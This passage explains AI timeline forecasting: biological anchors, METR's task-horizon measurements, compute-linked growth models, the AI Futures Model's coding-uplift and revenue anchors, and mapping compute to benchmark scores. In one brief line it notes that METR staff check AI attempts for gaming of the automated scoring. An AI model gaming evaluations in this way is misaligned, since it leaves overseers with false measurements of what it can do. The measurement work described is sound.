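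Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the transformer and a better balance between network size and amount of data. On this account, developers got much of their "algorithmic progress" by running a few old ideas on more chips. The experiments stop around five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 runs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But if the account is even partly right, a simulation shouldn't draw growth in computation and algorithmic progress independently. Simulated futures with slow growth in computation should usually have slow algorithmic progress too.

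### Fixed inputs and impossible observations

Cotra's distribution for the compute threshold spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, but she gave each anchor a single rate of algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, objected that this made the model overconfident. He wanted the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of computation to be represented by distributions that change over time.

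As with spending, the fixed values leave a forecaster with nothing to update. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year in every simulated history, 3-fold progress never occurs, and its likelihood ratio is zero divided by zero. Adding measurement error makes the ratio exactly 1, so the most surprising number in the record still has no effect on the forecast.

A small example shows the effect a distribution would have had. Suppose physical computation grows 2.8-fold a year, algorithms improve at one of three rates, and the threshold is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 20 orders of magnitude above the largest run of 2020. The table gives the years until arrival.

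| Algorithmic progress per year | Probability | Gap of 8 | Gap of 12 | Gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 60% | 14 | 21 | 36 |
| 2-fold | 30% | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| 3-fold | 10% | 9 | 13 | 22 |

Arrival within 20 years counts as early. One of the three gaps gives early arrival at the slowest rate, and two of the three do at each of the faster rates. The probability of early arrival is 20% + 20% + 6.7%, or 46.7%. Early arrival and 3-fold progress have a joint probability of 6.7%, so the probability of 3-fold progress given early arrival is 6.7/46.7, or 14%. Given late arrival, it is 3.3/53.3, or 6%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3. Observing 3-fold progress would still be a surprise, with a prior probability of only 10%, but the model can now use that observation to update the probability of early arrival.

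Hobbhahn's adapted model also has fixed rates, so he did not make this repair himself. In his model, algorithms halve the requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which is 1.5- to 1.7-fold progress a year, so 3-fold progress would have been just as impossible. Changing the rate, the network size and the weights on the anchors moved his median to about 2036, compared with about 2052 under Cotra's settings. He then widened his personal forecast by hand to allow for the missing uncertainty, which put its median at about 2041. He also expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did, but later withdrew that view because he had relied on a high-precision number format that AI developers no longer normally use. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

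Alexander suggests that distributions would also have let a formal sensitivity analysis identify algorithmic progress as a crucial input while there was still time to study it. As it was, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. This increased the odds from 15/85 to 35/65, a factor of 3.05. She inferred that her observations and further thinking since 2020 had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

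Much of that factor came from further thinking, though, and the largest item was a change to the hypothesis itself. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine learning work would be enough, since AI could then speed up its own development and learn to do the other work soon afterwards. This lower bar makes early arrival more likely without any new observation. That is a good reason to change a forecast, but it means the 3.05 reflects a change of definition as well as two years of evidence.

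The lower bar also changed her view of the anchors. She had favoured long horizons mainly because of the need to learn new skills efficiently, but a model that automates AI research might not need to do so. Programming also offers plenty of data and quick feedback. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor for language models simply scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of around one second.

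Other changes were closer to ordinary evidence. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, which she counted as a modest update because she had already given it an 80% chance of working. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. She raised her 2020 figure for operations per dollar nearly tenfold, and she accepted that profitable AI would draw more money and effort into research than she had projected from trends. In the other direction, companies had been slower than she expected to build products on language models, and she now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely.

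One result from that year shows that the direction of an update can depend on the model. The Chinchilla study found that developers had been training language models on too little data for their size. Biological anchors bases the size of the network on the brain, so needing more data for a given size raises the computation required for training and pushes arrival later. Some readers of Cotra's update found this backwards, because researchers had just learned to get better performance from the same computation. In a model that fixes performance instead of size, the same result brings arrival closer.

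### The dispute over the method

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that biological anchors was an elaborate model built around one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also noted briefly that the algorithmic forecast depended on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander answers the main criticism by pointing out that every forecast assumes some background conditions, and that the model contributes something useful by turning them into a date. But he concedes the wider point that the result could depend on one or two weakly supported inputs.

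Which inputs matter most depends on whose numbers one uses. With the superforecasters' inputs, spending mattered most. Their halving time for algorithms was 1.6 years, according to Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, which is close to the shorter of Cotra's two. An input can matter a great deal and still look unimportant in a comparison like this if everyone consulted is wrong about it in the same direction.

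Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected more radically in a dialogue about the report that the anchors have no bearing on the date. He argued that evolution, brains and AI developers use computation in such different ways that we can't infer how much one will need from how much another used. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Karnofsky replied that he would take an analysis based on power seriously if AI had reliably improved as its power use grew, as it has with computation, and if there were no better measure. He also thought human engineers could probably use computation at least as well as evolution did, which would make evolution's total a useful upper limit.

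Yudkowsky also proposed a check that can be run now. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the debate, quotes his argument that if algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since the years before deep learning, then the older methods with 50 times the computation should reproduce anything deep learning did in 2021. He clearly thought they couldn't. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues offer a partial answer, for a later change of method. The efficiency gap between old and new designs widens with scale, so no single multiplier describes it. This counts against the fixed exchange rate between algorithms and computation that biological anchors uses. It doesn't show that the exchange is meaningless, since the rate can still be measured at any given scale.

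Yudkowsky's expectations have a mixed record. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He expected new methods to take over. Alexander finds no such shift by February 2026, and credits Cotra with correctly expecting smooth, measurable progress. But Yudkowsky also said that AI would probably arrive well before 2050, and that now looks like the better forecast.

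Karnofsky's defence of the model asks less of it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one enormous exercise in trial and error, and that the model leaves out things sure to matter, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data. He uses it to mark out which probabilities are reasonable:

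| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

The lower limits for 2060 and 2100 depend on computation becoming so plentiful that even enormous training runs are affordable. Faster growth strengthens them, and only a long wait could count against them. But his ceiling of 50% for 2036 rests partly on the claim that long-horizon training would be out of reach by then, and the growth data bear directly on that claim. At the rates Epoch AI now estimates, the ceiling looks too low. Cotra had suggested reading her output as a rough central estimate, so readers mistaking a bound for a forecast can't fully explain the miss.

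Alexander defends more of the original. He thinks correcting one input, algorithmic progress, would have brought the forecast very close to what people now believe, and that the strange anchors did no harm because the highest and lowest cancelled out. He writes that the estimates "barely change" if only the most plausible anchor is kept. That is a bit generous, because the medium-horizon anchor alone reaches a 50% chance around 2044, while the full mixture reaches it in the early 2050s. He leaves open whether the averaging worked as intended or Cotra got lucky.

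In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a critic rejects this reasoning. Averaging helps when several estimates of the same quantity have independent errors, but not when the process that produced them doesn't track that quantity. The critic takes the evolution anchor, in which most of the computation happens in nematode worms, as a sign of this problem. Even if absurd estimates at the two ends cancel in the average, they may still be a reason to distrust the estimates in the middle.

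The reply also points out that the model doesn't track progress from letting systems compute for longer before answering. Developers have improved their systems partly this way since late 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first such "reasoning" models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Alexander knows about the change but thinks it is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter on LessWrong agreed, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

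A defender of the model could also count the gain as algorithmic progress, because it lets developers reach a given level of performance with less training. But if every unexpected improvement is counted as algorithmic progress, no improvement can show that effective compute was the wrong thing to measure. A fair test would specify in advance how much algorithms should improve and on which tasks, and count any improvement beyond that as a failed prediction.

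### METR's results and the anchor based on seconds

Alexander thinks METR's task measurements rule out the anchor based on seconds, since AI systems can already do most tasks of that length without having become transformative. If so, part of the threshold would be testable before transformative AI arrives. But METR's time horizon and Cotra's horizon length measure different things, so the argument needs a premise that connects them.

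One candidate premise is that a system can only do tasks as long as its training horizon. OpenAI's Dota program is a counterexample, since it learned to play whole games with a horizon much shorter than a game. Even if the premise were true, success on tasks lasting hours would show that developers had trained with horizons of hours, but not what training with a horizon of seconds could achieve with more computation.

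A better premise is that developers have already spent the computation the short-horizon anchor calls for, with feedback every few seconds, and have not produced transformative AI. That would be evidence against the anchor, but it depends on effective compute, not on METR's task lengths. It is also unclear whether the premise holds, because the value of the 2025 run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in terms of 2020 algorithms depends on the rate of software progress. If progress is 3-fold a year, the run is worth about 10²⁹ FLOP, around 1% of the anchor's median, and most of the anchor's range is still untried. If progress is 10-fold a year, the run is worth 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, five times the median, and more than half of the range has been tried without producing transformative AI. Developers also mix next-word prediction with practice on longer tasks, so nobody has tested short horizons alone.

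METR's results count against the idea that AI becomes transformative once it can do tasks that take people a few seconds. Cotra's anchor never implied that, and she gave the anchor more weight in 2022, after watching language models improve for two years.

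## Task-horizon models and how to run them forward

Task-horizon models take METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and extrapolate the trend to a length that would mark advanced AI. Anyone can track task length from one AI release to the next, unlike the compute threshold in biological anchors.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR first hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these contractors are skilled but new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project would usually be faster. Leaving out failed attempts, however, makes the time estimates shorter, and ErnestScribbler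 finds that counting them would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%.

An AI system then attempts every task, usually six times, and METR scores the attempts automatically. Its staff also look for attempts that gamed the scoring. Then they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the AI system's time horizon, and s sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and s are the values that best explain the passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, which is why h is the 50% time horizon.

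Suppose h is five hours and s is 0.6 (an assumed value). The formula gives an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task, 65% at two and a half hours, 35% at ten hours and 14% at forty. The system's 80% time horizon is therefore one hour, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average over tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

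The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

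### The measured trend

To find a trend, METR takes the systems that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their time horizons:

log₂ h = a + (release date) / D

D is the doubling time and a is a constant. Two points are enough for a rough estimate of D. METR currently estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every five months. Fitting a line to all the record-setting systems since 2023 gives a somewhat shorter doubling time of 4.3 months.

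METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of the task suite, lists the doubling times for both versions:

| Systems released | Original suite, 170 tasks | Revised suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest systems, so the first row of the revised column uses their original scores. The change in the second row came mostly from changes to the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. A forecaster using "a time horizon of 100 hours by next December" as an observation therefore has to specify the task suite.

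Fithian's result offers a partial explanation for the faster growth since 2023, because record-setting systems were then crossing the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. It can't explain all of the faster growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was already past that stretch at 60 minutes, and the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months from there to Opus 4.5.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated. With few failures left to fit, the estimates also became more sensitive to how the data were analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May METR warned that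 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the system could do, although the results were consistent with roughly the existing trend.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite has much longer tasks than the old one, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

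It also includes tasks that call for judgement, where progress is harder to measure. METR asked AI systems to design evaluations that it could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Faisal adds that the staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every system a year earlier was clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to fit a doubling time, so the 3.6-month doubling time applies to work that a program can check.

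### Constant doubling time

The simplest timeline model extends the line:

time to arrival = D × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, and counting a work month as 167 hours and a work year as 2,000, the formula gives these dates:

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Date if D is 3.6 months | Date if D is 7 months |
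|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One work year | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Three work years | 7.2 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |

Doubling the target, or halving the estimate of the current horizon, delays arrival by one doubling time, D. An error in D matters more the further away the target is, because it applies to every doubling.

The same equation predicts the horizon on any earlier date, since h doubles every D. Cotra (2026) made a prediction of this kind in January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Measured from the release of Opus 4.5, those percentiles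 correspond to doubling times of about eight and four months respectively, so her uncertainty about D became a range of horizons that could be checked against observations at the end of the year.

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the figure literally, but she judged her forecast much too conservative. The November estimate of about a work week, which is based on a different set of tasks, is close to her 80th percentile.

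To run this model as a Monte Carlo simulation, a forecaster draws D, the current horizon and the target from distributions. D affects both near-term observations and the arrival date, whereas the target affects only the arrival date. If most of the forecaster's uncertainty is about the target, runs with the same horizon next year will have widely scattered arrival dates.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written in early 2026 after the revised estimates came out, describes the 3.6-month doubling time as probably temporary. It attributes much of the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Developers could increase this kind of training very quickly while it used a small share of their computation, but not once it used a large share. On this account, the doubling time should return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace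 would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicts, or roughly two years ahead of it.

The November estimate shows no slowdown on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the three measures that clearly accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much, which matters for any definition of advanced AI that covers more than programming.

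### Growth tied to computation

A constant doubling time leaves out the cause of the growth. If horizons have grown because developers kept buying more computation, then growth should slow when spending does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive how much it should slow. They use two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training computation, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is some smooth function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how quickly algorithms improve, which depends on E, the computation that developers use for experiments. β is positive, so improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ, also positive, sets how much increasing E helps.

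Write g for a quantity's growth rate, meaning the yearly change in its logarithm. The derivation has four steps.

1. Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A)). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computation rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g(A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms grow too fast, A^β outpaces E^λ and their growth slows down. If they grow too slowly, it speeds up. Growth settles where the two keep pace, at g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E).

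3. Suppose developers split their research computation between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Then C and E both grow at the rate of the total, R, and the first step becomes g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R).

4. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research computation both grew at roughly constant rates. With λ and β fixed, γ must then have been constant as well, which makes F a power law, Y = constant × (A × C)^γ.

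If γ stays constant after 2025, forecasting takes a single line:

future horizon growth = future computation growth × (past horizon growth / past computation growth)

Halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI has the fullest record of both, and its computation and horizon grew at nearly the same rate. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If computation also grew 3.3-fold a year, slowing it to 1.8-fold would lengthen the horizon's doubling time to 14 months.

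Two steady trends over the same six years can't establish that one caused the other. The causal claim comes from the equations, so Whitfill and colleagues looked for a consequence they could test. If F is a power law, then AI systems with the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute should fall on a straight line in a plot of log horizon against log training compute, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms.

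The study used two families of openly available language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained by nearly identical methods. It inferred time horizons from other benchmarks for most of the 30 data points. It also tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single common slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of computation.

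The points levelled off somewhat at the top. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had less data than it could have used. After a correction for this, the common slope explained 94.9%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and some levelling off remains. Any other theory with a constant γ would also pass it.

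If algorithmic progress was about 3.5-fold a year, as they estimate, and time horizons and training computation each grew 3.3-fold a year, γ is about 0.5. Ten times the training computation with unchanged algorithms would then make the time horizon about three times longer.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computation, which grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. It assumes that growth after 2030 stays at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than under the simple trend.

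The delay is longer at 80% because more of the distance remains when the slowdown begins:

delay = doublings left at the slowdown × (slow doubling time − fast doubling time)

Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 months to 25. A milestone 2.5 doublings away arrives 45 months late, and one 4.5 doublings away arrives 81 months late. (These are round numbers, chosen to come close to the published delays.)

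The 2033 date for a one-month horizon already looks too late. It assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months until the slowdown, but the measured horizon reached about a work week in November 2026, two doublings short of a month. At the current pace, it would reach a month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. The slowdown could still delay longer milestones.

Recent growth also casts doubt on the proportionality itself. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about 10-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about 3-fold, without a matching acceleration in computation. That shouldn't happen if the ratio between the two growth rates is fixed. One could defend the long-run relation by treating the shift to reinforcement learning as a one-off gain in algorithms, but the model would then need a term for such gains, and its forecast for any particular year would be less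 certain.

Whitfill and colleagues also state a limit on their result. Their second equation treats experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, so human and AI researchers add nothing. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more computation. They sketch a version with human labour, which gives the same result as long as the workforce grows at about the same rate as computation, a condition that would fail if AI did the research.

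### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project allows for both AI that speeds up research and a slowdown in computation. Its first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each simulation run goes through the following loop.

1. Computation and the human workforce grow along paths that can slow down, for instance because of limits on chip production, investment or energy.

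2. Engineers and AI systems together produce code for experiments. As AI takes over more coding tasks, the company can carry out experiments faster, but it still has only so much computation to run them on.

3. The experiments improve the company's software. Better software and more training computation both raise effective compute.

4. Higher effective compute makes AI better at coding and at choosing and interpreting experiments, which feeds back into the second step. The run reaches the Automated Coder when effective compute crosses a required level.

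In the original version, the forecaster set that level by choosing the task length that would correspond to an Automated Coder, and the model calculated how much additional effective compute was needed to reach it. Horizon doublings therefore depend on effective compute, and only indirectly on calendar time.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that effective compute grows 50-fold a year, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, with 5-fold growth in computation and 10-fold in software. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling takes about half an order of magnitude of effective compute. The table starts from Epoch's estimate and shows how the doubling time changes when only the growth rates change.

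| Change in growth | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50-fold | 3.6 months |
| Computation slows to 2-fold a year | 20-fold | 4.7 months |
| AI doubles the speed of software progress | 500-fold | 2.3 months |
| Both | 200-fold | 2.7 months |

The example leaves out one effect that the full model includes. With less computation there are fewer experiments, so software progress slows as well.

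Doublings may also become easier or harder. AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The AI Futures Project therefore favours a superexponential trend, in which each doubling needs a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before. Critics doubt that the data support this. Users of the model can instead choose an exponential trend or one in which doublings get harder.

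The choice matters more for distant targets. Six doublings raise a 40-hour horizon to about 15 months of work. If effective compute grows steadily and each doubling takes 3.6 months, this increase takes 22 months. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 17 months, and if each later one takes 10% more, it takes 28 months. When doubling times shrink by 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, because 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) adds up to 36.

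After the Automated Coder, the simulation models research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The second stage ends when AI matches the top human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress can then speed up sharply, or it can stall until more computation is available if research taste improves too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding good ideas.

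### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to locate the Automated Coder milestone, citing two problems. First, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. Second, people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, so their predictions differ enormously. The table for constant doubling times illustrates the first problem. Even with a doubling every 3.6 months, moving the target from one work month to three work years delays arrival by more than a year and a half.

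The group's preferred anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides. If that grows exponentially, three numbers give a date:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

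Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

Changing one number at a time shows what matters:

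| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2 now | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 4 now | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |

The figure of 32 is the median uplift at the milestone in the full model. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, which is the main advantage of this anchor. Present-day uplift is much less certain. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, the typical answer from Anthropic employees was 4 times.

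The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of this kind. According to Anthropic's employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings at about two months each. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the last survey followed an unusually capable release, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still correct if employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, but it is too short if they have begun to exaggerate more.

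In the full model, the forecaster sets today's uplift and its doubling time, and the simulation calculates the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. Uplift minus one grows almost exponentially at first, and its growth speeds up as the milestone approaches.

The revenue anchor works more like the time-horizon one. The group fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's yearly revenue to AI capability, then guessed the revenue at which the Automated Coder would exist. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale based on many benchmarks. Revenue had grown 10-fold for every 15 points of ECI. In the model, ECI was then rising by 15 points a year, so the curve implies 10-fold revenue growth a year. The group expected a slowdown and set its median at 5- to 7-fold growth a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends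 on how much computation a company devotes to serving customers and how much profit it takes.

Each author weights the three anchors, with most of the weight on uplift, and the model combines the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements, because one person chose the parameters for all three anchors, and the group acknowledges that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

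### Which observations each model can use

An observation can enter the calculation directly if the simulation produces it for each run.

| Observation by a stated date | Constant doubling time | Growth tied to computation | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computation spent on AI research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coding uplift | No | No | Yes |
| Speed-up of AI progress due to AI | No | No | Yes |
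| Revenue of the leading AI company | No | No | Yes, with the revenue anchor |
| ECI score | No | No | Yes |
| Score on one named benchmark | No | No | No |

The first two models respond differently to news about data centres. If a large construction project falls two years behind schedule, Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts a shorter time horizon in later years, while the forecast from a constant doubling time stays the same. But Whitfill and colleagues used a single projection of spending as an input, so a forecaster who wants a likelihood ratio from the delay has to draw the spending path from a distribution, as with the fixed inputs of biological anchors.

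Coding uplift and the speed-up of AI progress are easy to mix up. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Faster engineers still have to wait for experiments to run, so speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes a much larger productivity gain. Someone who enters METR's November estimate for Anthropic as coding uplift would mistake a major surprise for an expected result, since Kokotajlo had already put coding uplift at 2 in August.

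The observation "coding uplift of at least 3 by December" could hold in a survey of employees but not in a controlled trial held the same week. Before using it, the forecaster has to specify the kind of measurement and include its likely bias in the observation model.

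## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute

Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff speeds model produce amounts of computation, not test scores. An observation model can link the two in four steps:

1. Multiply the training computation in each run by the gains from better algorithms, which gives effective compute.
2. Convert effective compute into a general level of capability.
3. Convert capability into an expected score on the benchmark, using an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling.
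4. Add scatter around the expected score, because equally capable AI systems get different scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a scale for the middle steps. It grew out of a statistical model that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. Few of those systems were tested on the same benchmarks, so the model jointly estimates each system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty.

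### From computation to capability

Each AI system gets a single capability number, C, which depends on its training computation, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the rate at which capability rises with the logarithm of computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Writing b as k × ln A plus a constant turns the right-hand side into k × ln(A × F) plus that constant, where A × F is effective compute.

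Estimating k requires AI systems that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues had three such families of four systems each, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the frontier systems and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

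The published index stretches this scale, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. The two are 0.84 apart on the original scale, so one original unit is worth about 24 ECI points. Ten times the effective compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units, or about 9 points:

predicted ECI = ECI now + 9 × log₁₀(growth in effective compute)

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 6-fold, effective compute grows 30-fold and the ECI should rise by about 13 points a year. That is close to the recent rate of 14, but the agreement is partly circular because the 6-fold figure came from the growth in capability.

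A comparison with time horizons is a somewhat better test. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ten times the effective compute should then make the horizon about 3.5 times longer, and Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies about 3 times. (Both calculations rely partly on the same Llama systems.)

The weak point is k, which differs a lot between the three families:

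| Family | k | ECI points per tenfold effective compute | Yearly gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 10 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 11 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 7 | 20-fold |

Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs, and they trust it less than the others. A simulation can include this uncertainty, but it has to sample the last two columns jointly, taking both values from the same row, because if compute contributes less to capability, algorithms must have contributed more to the observed progress. Within each row, better algorithms add between 7 and 9 ECI points a year. Mixing values from different rows gives a range of 4 to 14, and most of that spread is an error.

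The formula also assumes that k stays constant as algorithms improve. In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which is evidence against this assumption. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test it.

### From capability to a score

The next step uses a logistic curve:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a system whose capability equals D should score 50%. The slope α depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes an AI system from failing most of them to passing most of them.

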